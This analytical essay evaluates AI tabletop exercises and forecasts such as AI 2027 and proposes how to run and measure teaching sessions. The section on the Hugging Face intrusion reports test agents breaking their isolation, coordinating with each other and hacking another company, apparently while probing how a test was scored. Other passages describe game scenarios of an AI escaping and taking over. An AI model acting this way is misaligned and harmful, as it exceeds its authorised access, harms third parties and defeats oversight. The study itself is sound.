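|---|---|---|
| Technology companies race each other | The leading American companies were very close together at the end of 2025 | Hit, but an easy one |
| Cyber capabilities become a major source of instability | OpenAI's agents broke into another company | Hit on the capability, miss on who used it |
| No company delays deployment over safety | OpenAI paused some training and shelved a release | Miss so far |
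| Spies steal model weights or research secrets | A successful theft might never become public | Cannot be judged |
| The side that is behind attacks the leader | The games place this just before transformative AI | Too early to judge |

The race was easy to predict because companies were already competing when the designers wrote the rules. Green's table compares each method with chance, which shows how much it added. The AI games have no such baseline, but a newspaper reader in 2024 would probably have predicted the race too.

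### The Hugging Face intrusion and the pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Intelligence Rising includes automated hacking tools, but a human team has to decide to use them, since nobody plays the AI. The AI Futures Project's exercise is closer to what happened because someone plays the AI. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario is closer still, because its players have to advise the president on a cyberattack before they learn that AI agents were responsible. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its own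 agents had probably carried it out.

The agents' apparent motive was much less dramatic than the AIs' motives in the games. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. In Adler's game the AI's goal was to survive, and in another session it was to gain power. Newcomers who had played only those games might look for an AI with a grand plan and overlook one that causes serious harm while trying to do well on a test.

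The pauses that followed fit the games less well. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, Reuters relayed a report that the company had also shelved the October release of a new model, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, no team ever delayed a transformative system over imminent safety concerns.

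These decisions suggest that players refuse to wait partly because their session is almost over, so a teacher who uses this storyline should also mention the pauses. They don't refute the facilitators' observation, which concerns the last and most valuable system in the race. OpenAI may have found it easier to wait because it expected to have another model to sell later.

### The authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

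*AI 2027* is much easier to score because it gives dates and numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They considered most of the qualitative predictions on schedule, but acknowledged that some were already true when the scenario came out.

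The individual results vary a lot:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

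The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged their 15 numerical predictions within categories first, because seven concern computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75 per cent, and the median 84 per cent. The authors deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method.

One measure is ambiguous because the graph the authors published contained an error. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph. Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research fell behind the forecast mainly because they decided their starting estimate had been too high.

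The overall figure can be turned into a new date. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its takeoff begins 21 months later, in January 2027, and ends after 33 months. At 65 per cent of the pace, these periods become:

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

The takeoff would then run from about the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so their adjusted range is mid-2028 to mid-2030. The project's later estimates of the pace were higher, at 75 per cent and 70 to 90 per cent.

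Few outsiders have checked these predictions. The newsletter Second Thoughts asked whether *AI 2027* was coming true but relied partly on its authors' own scores. One author replied that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast and that the company valuation had roughly caught up.

Other people's forecasts offer a more independent comparison. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had also expected higher benchmark scores than AI achieved. A forecaster writing in Planned Obsolescence somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* did well on revenue, but despite its detailed story, it made the common error of expecting too high a score on SWE-bench.

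Kokotajlo's earlier record is better known. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario for the following five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, most of it came true, but American restrictions on chip exports to China came in 2022 instead of 2024, and the expected wave of AI propaganda did not appear. This assessment isn't independent either, since Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

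So far, people could grade only the part of *AI 2027* that mostly extends existing trends. A good score for 2025 is weak evidence about whether AI will later deceive its developers or whether governments will lose control of the race. A detailed story is also unlikely to come true as a whole. If it contained ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, the chance of all ten would be about 11 per cent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts this improbability because specific hypotheses are useful even when each one is improbable.

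### How to get a forecast out of a game

Most games don't produce predictions that can be checked against what happened. A player who has China invade Taiwan isn't claiming that China will do so, and in Avin's early games players were encouraged to try some unlikely actions. Many lessons are also conditional. If players find that a treaty without inspections collapses, nobody can check this until real governments sign such a treaty.

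Organisers could ask players for forecasts separately, before and after a session. The questions could resemble those the AI Futures Project put to its readers in January 2026, when it invited them to predict that year's benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion about AI. Some questions should also be about behaviour, such as whether a leading AI company will publicly delay a release over safety within 12 months, to test what players learned from the game itself.

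Suppose that a newcomer gives this a 30 per cent chance before playing and 10 per cent afterwards, because nobody in the game was willing to wait. A common way to grade such answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a company does delay a release, the newcomer's scores are:

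before: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

after: (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

On this question, the game made the newcomer's expectations less accurate. One surprising event could do that to anyone, so organisers would need results from many questions and players before they could tell whether the game helps or hurts.

Predictions have to be worded precisely enough for people to agree later on whether they came true. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's reply to *AI 2027*, predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of that year. Its author deserves credit for making a public prediction, but people could argue for a long time about whether the Hugging Face intrusion counts as particularly scary. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* asks forecasters for intermediate predictions as well. These would be particularly useful to a teacher, who could return to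 the first answers while the class still remembers the game.

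## Could an exercise mislead the people it teaches?

Exercises could push players' beliefs in the same wrong direction every time. This would be more serious than the bad luck of one surprising event making a newcomer's forecast look worse after a game than before it. Players might overrate whatever they have just imagined, or absorb conclusions that the designers built in. They might also mistake a caricature of China for the real country, come to see an AI race as normal, or adopt the organisers' politics while thinking they were learning facts.

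### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Merely imagining an event can make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Afterward, those who had imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did.

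The psychologist Reynolds and co-authors list six studies with results of this kind. In one of them, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and both groups came to believe more strongly that the event they imagined could happen to them. Wishful thinking can't explain the arrest result, because nobody wants to be arrested. An AI exercise also asks people to imagine something unwelcome, and for hours instead of minutes.

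The effect may matter most for events that people consider improbable. In the experiments in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder defendant who claimed that his DNA matched the evidence by coincidence. They seemed to take this claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. A tabletop session gives a newcomer who doubts that an AI could seize power a detailed example of how it might happen, perhaps their first.

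Detail can also mislead people by making a scenario seem more likely. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge that two events together are more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. An invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break alone, but the average estimates were 0.47 per cent for both events and 0.14 per cent for the break alone. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on a rationalist forum that retells the experiment, advises readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's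 predictions.

The story played out in a game, like a detailed written scenario, is unlikely to come true in full because every step has to happen. If an AI takeover takes ten steps, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Players never have to multiply these probabilities, because the facilitator rules on one step at a time and each result becomes a fact for the next round. They could find all ten rulings reasonable even though the whole story was unlikely.

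Organisers have two good replies. One is that a disaster can happen in more than one way, so its total probability can be much higher than the probability of any one story that leads to it. If the ten-step story has an 11 per cent chance of happening, and there is a 10 per cent chance that humans lose control by some other route if it does not, the total risk is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.10, or about 20 per cent.

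The other reply is that people can learn by imagining. Some of the forecasters who read about Poland may have realised that an invasion was a plausible cause of a diplomatic break, and the group that gave the lower figure may not have thought of it. Similarly, a newcomer who has never considered how an AI could escape may start with an estimate close to zero for no good reason, so a higher estimate after the game could be an improvement. To find out, a teacher could ask which step the newcomer finds least convincing and whether the estimate falls when that step is removed. If it doesn't, the newcomer is probably responding to the story as a whole rather than to the reasons in it.

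Debriefing is the usual remedy, but the evidence suggests that what players discuss matters. Carroll asked some students to explain the imagined event as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. A debrief in which players explain how the disaster came about may therefore do nothing to weaken the effect. Carroll's second experiment is somewhat reassuring. In it, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team, which influenced whether they expected the team to be invited to a major end-of-season game, but not how many games they expected it to win.

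Tversky and Kahneman tested a more promising remedy. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher figure for the second question. Only 25 per cent made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11 per cent did when they also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A facilitator could likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures China steals a model, and in how many it steals a model and a war follows. No published study appears to have tested this, or any other kind of debrief, with players of an AI exercise.

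### Conclusions built into the rules

Many designers of these exercises were already worried about AI when they started designing them. If the same people also decide the outcomes of players' actions, a session may end badly because they expected it to. Levine criticized crisis games partly because readers would mistake such a result for a finding.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that because facilitators also helped design Intelligence Rising, they are "pushing narratives in particular directions", both explicitly and implicitly. They recruit new facilitators through their own professional networks, and the three who ran the 43 games are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI.

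A facilitator can influence the ending without being unfair to anyone. In many games, several teams deploy a transformative system in the final turn. This can happen when the facilitator announces that someone outside the game has independently made the key breakthrough, which lets teams that were behind catch up. Every extra system needs its own safety roll, so the announcement makes a bad ending more likely, but players will probably remember the disaster better than the announcement.

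The goals that designers give players may matter even more. A 2026 article in the online defence and strategy magazine War on the Rocks describes a wargame in which AI models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the models chose their own goals, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still found ways to back down. In the third, the authors gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

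This is suggestive, but the researchers ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the objective or the models' own tendencies explain the escalation. In earlier simulations by Kenneth Payne, players used tactical nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. His games differed from theirs in at least two ways, since his players had specified goals and chose their moves from a menu, and the researchers don't know which difference mattered. Language models may also take instructions more literally than people would.

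The result still gives teachers a reason to read the role descriptions closely. A newcomer assigned to win the race to AGI gets a different lesson from one assigned to keep their country safe, even if the rest of the session is the same. Wargames in general also give players a strong bias towards action, according to the article. A real government can go a month without doing anything new, but few players would want to spend a turn that way.

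Repeating a game can't reveal a bias that all the sessions share, so designers can't rule one out by pointing to patterns that recur across many runs. War on the Rocks compares running the same language model a thousand times to weighing a steak again and again while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. The comparison also applies to 43 games with the same core rules and three facilitators who regularly exchanged lessons.

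Changing the assumptions is a better test. The War on the Rocks article did this with objectives, and the AI Futures Project did it with worried governments. Both compared what happened in the games, but neither measured whether varied games leave newcomers with more accurate beliefs.

Organisers could also have someone other than the facilitator rule on players' actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that some wargames give this job to a "white cell" of one or more people who do nothing else, partly so that players don't doubt the facilitator's objectivity. This would help more if the white cell included someone who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely. Gruetzemacher's team would also like other groups to develop and run their own AI role-plays so that people can compare the lessons. If sceptics and worried designers built separate games and players raced in both, the racing would be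 harder to attribute to the designers' views.

### Playing people one doesn't know

The people who play Chinese leaders in Intelligence Rising are mostly Europeans and Americans. Of the 43 games, 34 took place in Europe or the United States, one took place in Singapore, and eight were fully remote. Players may therefore rehearse Western ideas about China for several hours with no one in the room able to correct them.

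The errors could affect political conclusions as well as details. In the games, players portrayed China as fairly rational and consistent in reducing existential risk, but when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, the broken agreements that followed tended to end badly for the world. Gruetzemacher has connected this pattern to current events, telling Axios that race conditions were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States and that this was exactly what people were seeing. He may be right, but players' portrayals of presidents are poor evidence, since even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

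Players also portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this reflects real uncertainty about what such a president would do, but it could also mean that many players were guessing. Organizers could test this by giving the role to people who have worked for Republican administrations. If their portrayals were much more alike, most of the variation probably came from the other players' lack of knowledge.

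Players don't always need to know the people they represent. Green's role-players, mostly students, were most accurate on the dispute between Iraq and Syria, perhaps because the situation left the two governments with few sensible choices, whoever was in charge. In an AI exercise, a newcomer who knows little about the Chinese government can also work out that any government has reason to improve its security after learning that a model was stolen.

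This defence is weaker where character and ideology matter. Green's players could pick from a list, while a player running China may have to invent a response to an American superintelligence. A specialist on Chinese policy could help by telling the group afterwards which of its decisions were implausible. Nobody appears to have tested whether such corrections change what newcomers believe about China, or whether newcomers mostly remember how the player portrayed its leader.

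### Rehearsing a race

Nearly every AI exercise in which players are rivals includes the United States and China. Newcomers might conclude that racing is what countries do, and that anyone who proposes an alternative is naive.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of an actual race from those of talking about one. They warn that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. Talk of a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because people who expect to lose have a reason to start racing.

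The invented race between companies A and B can show how this works. When half of all rushed systems were safe, a careful company scored 6 against a careful rival and 1 against a racer, while a racing company scored 5 and 3. If p is the chance that the rival races, a company can expect:

careful: 6 − 5p

racing: 5 − 2p

Racing becomes the better choice when p is above one third. Suppose each company's leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that the other company will race, attend an exercise where everyone races, and leave thinking the chance is 40 per cent. Both companies now have a reason to race, and each ends up with 3 instead of 6. The leaders' new belief comes true only because the exercise changed the beliefs of both companies' leaders.

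Companies also have reasons to promote this belief. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology firms making the case for a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. A newcomer who has heard this for years and then sees the same two rivals on the role cards may not notice that the exercise's designer chose this pairing.

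Organisers can reply that the competition is real and that leaving it out would mislead people more. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that for these two countries AI is a contest that the first to finish wins. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that race rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals. The dispute is therefore about whether the competition has a finishing line, and whether both sides could still choose to slow down.

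There seems to be no study of whether players expect or favour an AI race more after a session. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising have seen more simulated races than almost anyone, and they came away wanting agreements that would guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states. This is a small sign that rehearsing a race doesn't have to make people want one, although they were concerned about AI risk before they began. They also use some race rhetoric themselves, asking decision makers in their recommendations to consider Vladimir Putin's claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

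Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest looking for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. A designer could start a session with a treaty already in force and ask players to preserve it. The AI Futures Project's variant with an American-led pause comes close to this. A class that played both this variant and an ordinary race would at least see that the designer chooses the starting position, but nobody has reported whether newcomers who play both make better judgements about the real world.

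### Teaching or persuasion?

Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted the Trump administration to see the need for coordination, which he said was a matter of national security and had nothing to do with diversity policies. He presumably chose this framing to appeal to the administration. His paper with Avin, Fox and Saeri also recommends that governments consider strict regulation before there is a scientific consensus about the harm, and explore nationalisation early.

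Arguing for these policies is fine, but it becomes a problem when newcomers think they are attending a neutral lesson. One way to tell teaching from campaigning is to ask whether the organisers could count it as a success if a player understood everything and still disagreed with them.

Critics object to stories of superhuman AI for different reasons. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar in Belgrade, argues that speculation about such systems feeds the rhetoric of companies and pundits. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls *AI 2027* "speculative science fiction". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that a theoretical danger draws attention and resources away from people AI already harms, for example through automated weapons or surveillance.

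People with these doubts would want different changes to an exercise:

- Someone who doubts short timelines would want a game in which progress can stall. Ten years of play might end with AI only a little better than today's, and governments would have spent money preparing for something that didn't come.
- Someone who expects fast progress but doubts that AI could take over would object most to endings like the one in Washington, where players agreed that the escaped AI would win. They could reasonably ask the AI's player to carry out the takeover step by step, with a chance of failure each time.
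- Someone who shares Noema's concern would want attention to superintelligence to cost players something. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising welcome players' shift from privacy and bias to catastrophic risks, but to this critic it would look like the distraction itself.

An organiser who thinks people underrate the danger would find some of these changes unfair. If newcomers arrive with too little concern, a session that usually ends in a plateau could leave them more complacent. The designers of Intelligence Rising sped up progress for a similar reason, and they can cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts and professional forecasters underestimated the AI benchmark scores and computing power of 2024 and 2025. But forecasters who made predictions specifically for 2025 expected higher benchmark scores than AI achieved, so people's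 errors don't always need correcting in the same direction.

No choice of odds would satisfy everyone. Suppose an organiser thinks a powerful AI has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 5 per cent. If a die roll decides whether the AI in each session is misaligned, the organiser's odds would produce about ten misaligned AIs in 20 sessions and the sceptic's about one. A newcomer who plays once can't tell from the result which odds the facilitator used.

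Both sides could more easily agree to disclose the odds. Before the game, the facilitator could tell players how likely the AI is to be misaligned and who chose that figure, but keep the result of the roll secret. Newcomers could then ask how the same decisions might have turned out under the sceptic's odds. The designers of Intelligence Rising say they already use debriefs to disclose the game's bias towards fast progress.

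No published study appears to have tested whether players who know about such a bias correct for it. Carroll's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, because the students who imagined a Carter victory knew they were only imagining it, and it still influenced their predictions.

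## How should a session for newcomers be prepared, debriefed and measured?

Nobody appears to have published a tested plan for teaching newcomers about AI with a tabletop exercise. Most research on how to run a teaching simulation comes from medicine and nursing, where trainees treat a mannequin or an actor and then discuss what they did. The plan below adapts that research to a four-hour afternoon session with 12 newcomers, a facilitator and an assistant.

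### What players need beforehand

Persico, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Simulation Standard of Best Practice® Prebriefing*, recommend readings, videos or a quiz before a simulation, chosen to suit the learning goals. They concede that few studies link such preparation to better results, so the advice is based mostly on practice. A participant's comment after the Warsaw game about AI and animals, run by the organisation Sentient Futures, also supports it. The participant called the teams playing animal organisations "woefully underprepared", although those players worked in that field.

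A teacher can realistically ask players for half an hour of reading. Two pages of background, the same length as the World Climate briefing, can explain who builds advanced AI, why chips matter and what misalignment is. Players can then read one page from each of two contrasting scenarios, such as *AI 2027* and CFG's Plateau, so that they don't take one story for the expected future. The teacher should collect the first questionnaire before sending any of this, because the reading will change the answers.

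Jargon should stay only if it names something players can act on, such as "computing power", "safety test" or "model weights", which players can steal or protect. "Takeoff" can become "the period when AI improves very fast". Players also need to know the difference between a specialised tool and AGI, which several teams in Warsaw confused. A quick question can show whether players understand a term. For example, a facilitator can ask whether a company still has its model weights after thieves copy them. It does, but a newcomer who thinks of theft as losing something may plan the next move as if the weights were gone.

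Twelve people can form four teams of three: the US government, the Chinese government, a leading American company and its American rival. China's leading AI company can share a team with its government, since players in Intelligence Rising usually ran the two together. Smaller roles can leave people with little to do. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes a test of The Endgame, a game for about 40 people, in which three players represented the public and did little for two rounds except complain. Some players also couldn't tell whether the AI team was a superintelligence or a group of people misusing a powerful model. For newcomers, the assistant should therefore play the AI and explain at the start what it represents.

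Every team needs a one-page card that lists its goals, what it knows that others don't, three things it could do and one thing it can't do. The two governments' cards need the most work, because newcomers would otherwise have to guess how Chinese leaders or an American president would behave. Ideally, a specialist would check the Chinese card. No card should simply tell a team to win the race, since that would decide much of the lesson in advance.

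### The afternoon

In the table, "research" means studies of other simulations support the choice, "practice" means organisers or trainers recommend it, and "judgement" means it is only a reasonable guess.

| Start | Activity | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Briefing, ground rules and check of terms | 30 | Practice |
| 1.30 | Practice turn that doesn't count | 10 | Judgement |
| 1.40 | Round 1 | 25 | Judgement |
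| 2.05 | Pause for questions about the rules | 5 | Practice |
| 2.10 | Round 2 | 25 | Judgement |
| 2.35 | Break | 15 | Practice |
| 2.50 | Rounds 3 and 4 | 50 | Judgement |
| 3.40 | Short break and private notes | 10 | Practice |
| 3.50 | Debrief | 45 | Research for holding one; judgement for the length |
| 4.35 | Second questionnaire | 20 | Research |
| 4.55 | Spare time | 5 | Practice |

In the briefing, the facilitator explains what Persico and colleagues call the fiction contract, an agreement to treat the imagined situation as real for the afternoon. The facilitator also tells players that nobody will hold their decisions against them, and gives the odds that the AI is misaligned but not the result of the roll that decides it.

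A 25-minute round allows 5 minutes for news, 10 for talks and 10 for rulings. With four teams, each gets two and a half minutes for rulings, so each should attempt only one action that needs a ruling. Teams write the action and their reason for it on a slip of paper, for example "We are cutting safety work because we think our rival will finish next round." The slips take a few seconds to fill in, and the group can use them as a record in the debrief.

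Trainers disagree about interrupting play. *Effects of post-scenario debriefing versus stop-and-go debriefing in medical simulation training* (Schober, Kistemaker et al., 2019) reports that debriefing during a scenario is uncommon because people worry that interruptions make it less realistic. But a newcomer who misunderstands a rule can spend two hours learning the wrong thing, as the player who openly broke a treaty nearly did. A sensible compromise is to plan one pause for questions about the rules, and otherwise stop only if someone is distressed or a misunderstanding is about to decide the game. Discussion of strategy can wait for the debrief.

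Play should end at 3.40, even in the middle of a crisis, because otherwise the debrief will be cut. The facilitator needn't announce which round is last, and can promise to describe the following years whatever happens, so that players don't have to deploy a risky system just to find out how their story ends.

### A debrief in four steps

Decker, Sapp and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice®*, report that debriefs in the studies they reviewed lasted 15 to 45 minutes, and that one review found 20 to 30 minutes best. Longer sessions can tire people and overload them with information. An AI exercise still has reason to use the full 45 minutes, because players have to discuss whether the rules are realistic as well as their own decisions, whereas nurses practising on a mannequin already know that the emergency they are simulating can happen.

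Players first spend a few minutes writing down what surprised them. *Undergraduate nursing students perceptions of debriefing sessions* (Glennie, 2025) reviewed five studies in which students preferred to reflect alone before a group discussion. Reflecting alone may not help them learn more. Despite its title, *Self Debriefing Before Group Debriefing Increases Learner Outcomes* describes an experiment with 388 students in which knowledge gains were similar with and without an added solo debrief. For newcomers, the main benefit is that quiet players have something to say before a confident player explains the whole game.

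After five minutes for people to say how they feel, the group works through four questions.

1. **What happened? (10 minutes)** The facilitator reads out the slips in order, including the secret ones. Suppose the leading company cut its safety work in round 3 because it thought its rival was about to finish. The rival's slip shows that it had actually slowed down to run more tests.
2. **Why did it happen? (12 minutes)** The leading company's players explain what they knew at the time and what would have changed their minds. They might say that they would have waited if an inspector had confirmed the rival's progress. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a US government guide for medical teams, recommends discussing what went well too and avoiding blame.
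3. **Which events came from the rules? (10 minutes)** The facilitator goes through the biggest turning points and says whether a player, a die, a written rule or a ruling caused each one. If the rival's earlier breakthrough had a two-in-three chance, players should hear that number and who chose it. They then discuss how the game might have gone if the roll had failed.
4. **What would be different in the world? (8 minutes)** Real executives have more than ten minutes, and they have lawyers, boards and employees who can object. Each player names one lesson that they think would survive these differences, one that wouldn't, and a fact that they would want to check.

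Explaining an imagined event didn't weaken its effect in Carroll's experiment. The group should therefore also use the last step to describe how the same position could have ended well, although this remedy is untested.

### Do debriefs work?

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results of 46 samples with 2,136 participants or teams in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013). Those who held debriefs did better than comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 without the three most extreme studies. If scores follow a bell curve, the 0.67 figure means an average person who had a debrief would beat about 75 per cent of those who hadn't, instead of 50 per cent. The paper's reported improvement of about 25 per cent matches this change in rank, rather than a change in scores.

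The debriefs averaged 18 minutes, and longer ones didn't have noticeably larger effects. Debriefs with a facilitator had an effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without, but only two of the samples had no facilitator.

A newer analysis makes the case for facilitators less clear. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies and found a larger overall effect of 0.79. The most effective combinations included debriefs led by the teams themselves, with or without an objective record such as a video. But *Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education* reports that, among 57 nursing students, those with a facilitator gained better practical skills, though their knowledge was no better.

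For an AI exercise, teams could start with their own slips and discuss the first two questions among themselves. The facilitator has to lead the third, because only the facilitator knows where the odds came from. This order also lets players form their own views before they hear from the facilitator, whose rulings shaped the game.

Randomised evidence is consistent with this. In *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning*, people who had a computer debrief after a simulated newborn resuscitation did better on knowledge and on skills such as teamwork than people who had no debrief. Their lead in those skills was no longer statistically significant at a later session.

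These results are a good reason to hold a debrief, but they are weaker evidence of what newcomers will come to believe. Many studies in the 2013 analysis didn't assign people at random. They measured performance on tasks, and participants had about three debriefs on average. Unlike a surgical team, which can repeat an operation and see whether it goes better, a newcomer who has one debrief about an AI race has no later race in which to improve.

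### Four things to measure

A teacher can ask the same questions before the reading, at the end of the afternoon, and again about three months later, because early gains may fade. In the randomised trials combined in *Efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in advanced life support training*, trainees who used realistic simulations knew more at the end of the course than those taught traditionally, but three months later they had no advantage.

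Each kind of learning needs its own score. The review *Clinical simulation in health education* found that simulation improved skills but not knowledge, and a single combined score could have hidden the difference.

| Kind of learning | Example question | How to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Can a company still use its model after thieves copy the weights? | Right or wrong |
| Causal explanation | Two companies both want to be careful. Why might they race anyway, and what change would remove the reason? | One point each for the fear of being overtaken, how it changes their choices, and a change that would work |
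| Probability with reasons | How likely is a leading AI company to delay a release publicly over safety in the next 12 months? Give one reason for a higher number and one for a lower. | Mark the reasons now and the number when the year is over |
| Opposing view | Make the best case for the view of AI risk that you find least convincing. | Someone who holds that view judges whether it is fair |

The people marking the answers shouldn't know when each one was written, or they may give better marks to the later ones. The questions also have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. In *A comparison of rapid cycle deliberate practice and traditional reflective debriefing*, 164 emergency department staff scored about 90 per cent on a teamwork test before their training. A teacher can try the questions on a few other newcomers first and replace any that nearly everyone gets right.

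Repeating a question can help people remember the answer without understanding it. The last questionnaire could therefore add an unfamiliar case, such as two drug companies that each fear the other will skip a safety trial. A newcomer who can explain why both companies might then skip the trial has learned something that applies outside the game.

### Why enjoyment and worry are poor measures

It's worth asking newcomers whether they enjoyed the session, since bored people won't come back. But trainees in the life support trials were more satisfied with realistic simulations even though their advantage in knowledge didn't last. Ratings can also exaggerate success. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 1.07 in studies that used subjective ratings, including self-ratings, and 0.58 in studies that used objective measures.

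More worry is an even less reliable sign of learning. Suppose one player raises their estimate of the chance of an AI takeover from 5 to 40 per cent "because the AI won". Another lowers theirs from 40 to 25 per cent because they noticed that the AI needed four separate successes, one of which depended on a generous ruling. The second player has probably learned more, but an organiser who measured learning by worry would count only the first as a success.

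Worry can also discourage people. Faranda and colleagues cite research suggesting that very dire climate messages can make people fatalistic. A teacher should still ask how people feel, to make sure nobody goes home distressed, but keep those answers out of the learning score.

### A fair trial

To find out whether newcomers learn more from a game than from a text, researchers could assign people at random to one of three arms, the name for the groups that a trial compares:

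- people in the play arm take part in the exercise and its debrief;
- people in the reading arm read a written scenario alone;
- people in the discussion arm read the same scenario, then discuss it in a group with a facilitator.

All three arms should get the same background pages and take the same amount of time. The game should start from the scenario's opening situation, and the test shouldn't cover details that appear only in the text or only in the game. The same facilitators should lead the games and the discussions, so that one arm doesn't get better teachers.

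The most important comparison is between play and discussion. If players score higher than solo readers but no higher than the discussion group, talking about the future was probably what helped, and a teacher could get the same benefit without rules, dice or role cards. Researchers should name this comparison and one main score in advance, because three groups give three pairs to compare, and the chance that at least one pair shows a false difference is more than one in ten.

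### How many people would it take?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two arms. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 6 points. They accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none, which is the significance level. They also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which is the trial's power. On the bell curve, these choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of people needed in each arm is:

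n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175

This formula assumes that everyone's score is independent of everyone else's. Players in the same game share a facilitator, a set of dice rolls and an ending, so their answers will tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0.1 and each group has 10 people, the researchers have to multiply the sample by the design effect:

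1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

That raises the number of people needed from 175 to about 330, or 33 groups, in each arm where people meet in groups. Ten people in one game provide about as much information as five who never met.

People who read alone don't influence each other, so the researchers shouldn't apply the design effect to them. About 175 readers are enough, even for the comparison with 330 players, because both arms then contribute about the same amount of uncertainty:

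1.9 / 330 ≈ 1 / 175

The whole trial would need about 330 + 330 + 175 = 835 people. Like the sample size calculation, the analysis has to treat players as members of groups and each reader as a separate case. Treating players as independent too would make the results look more certain than they are. Readers count as separate cases only if researchers assign individuals at random. If they assigned whole classes, readers from the same class would share a teacher, and the reading arm would need a design effect as well.

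The intraclass correlation of 0.1 is an assumption and may be too low for some questions. A game that ends in disaster could push all ten players' estimates of the danger in the same direction. If the correlation were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7, and each group arm would need about 65 groups. Groups with the same facilitator may also resemble one another, so 33 games run by three people would be weaker evidence than 33 games run by 20 people.

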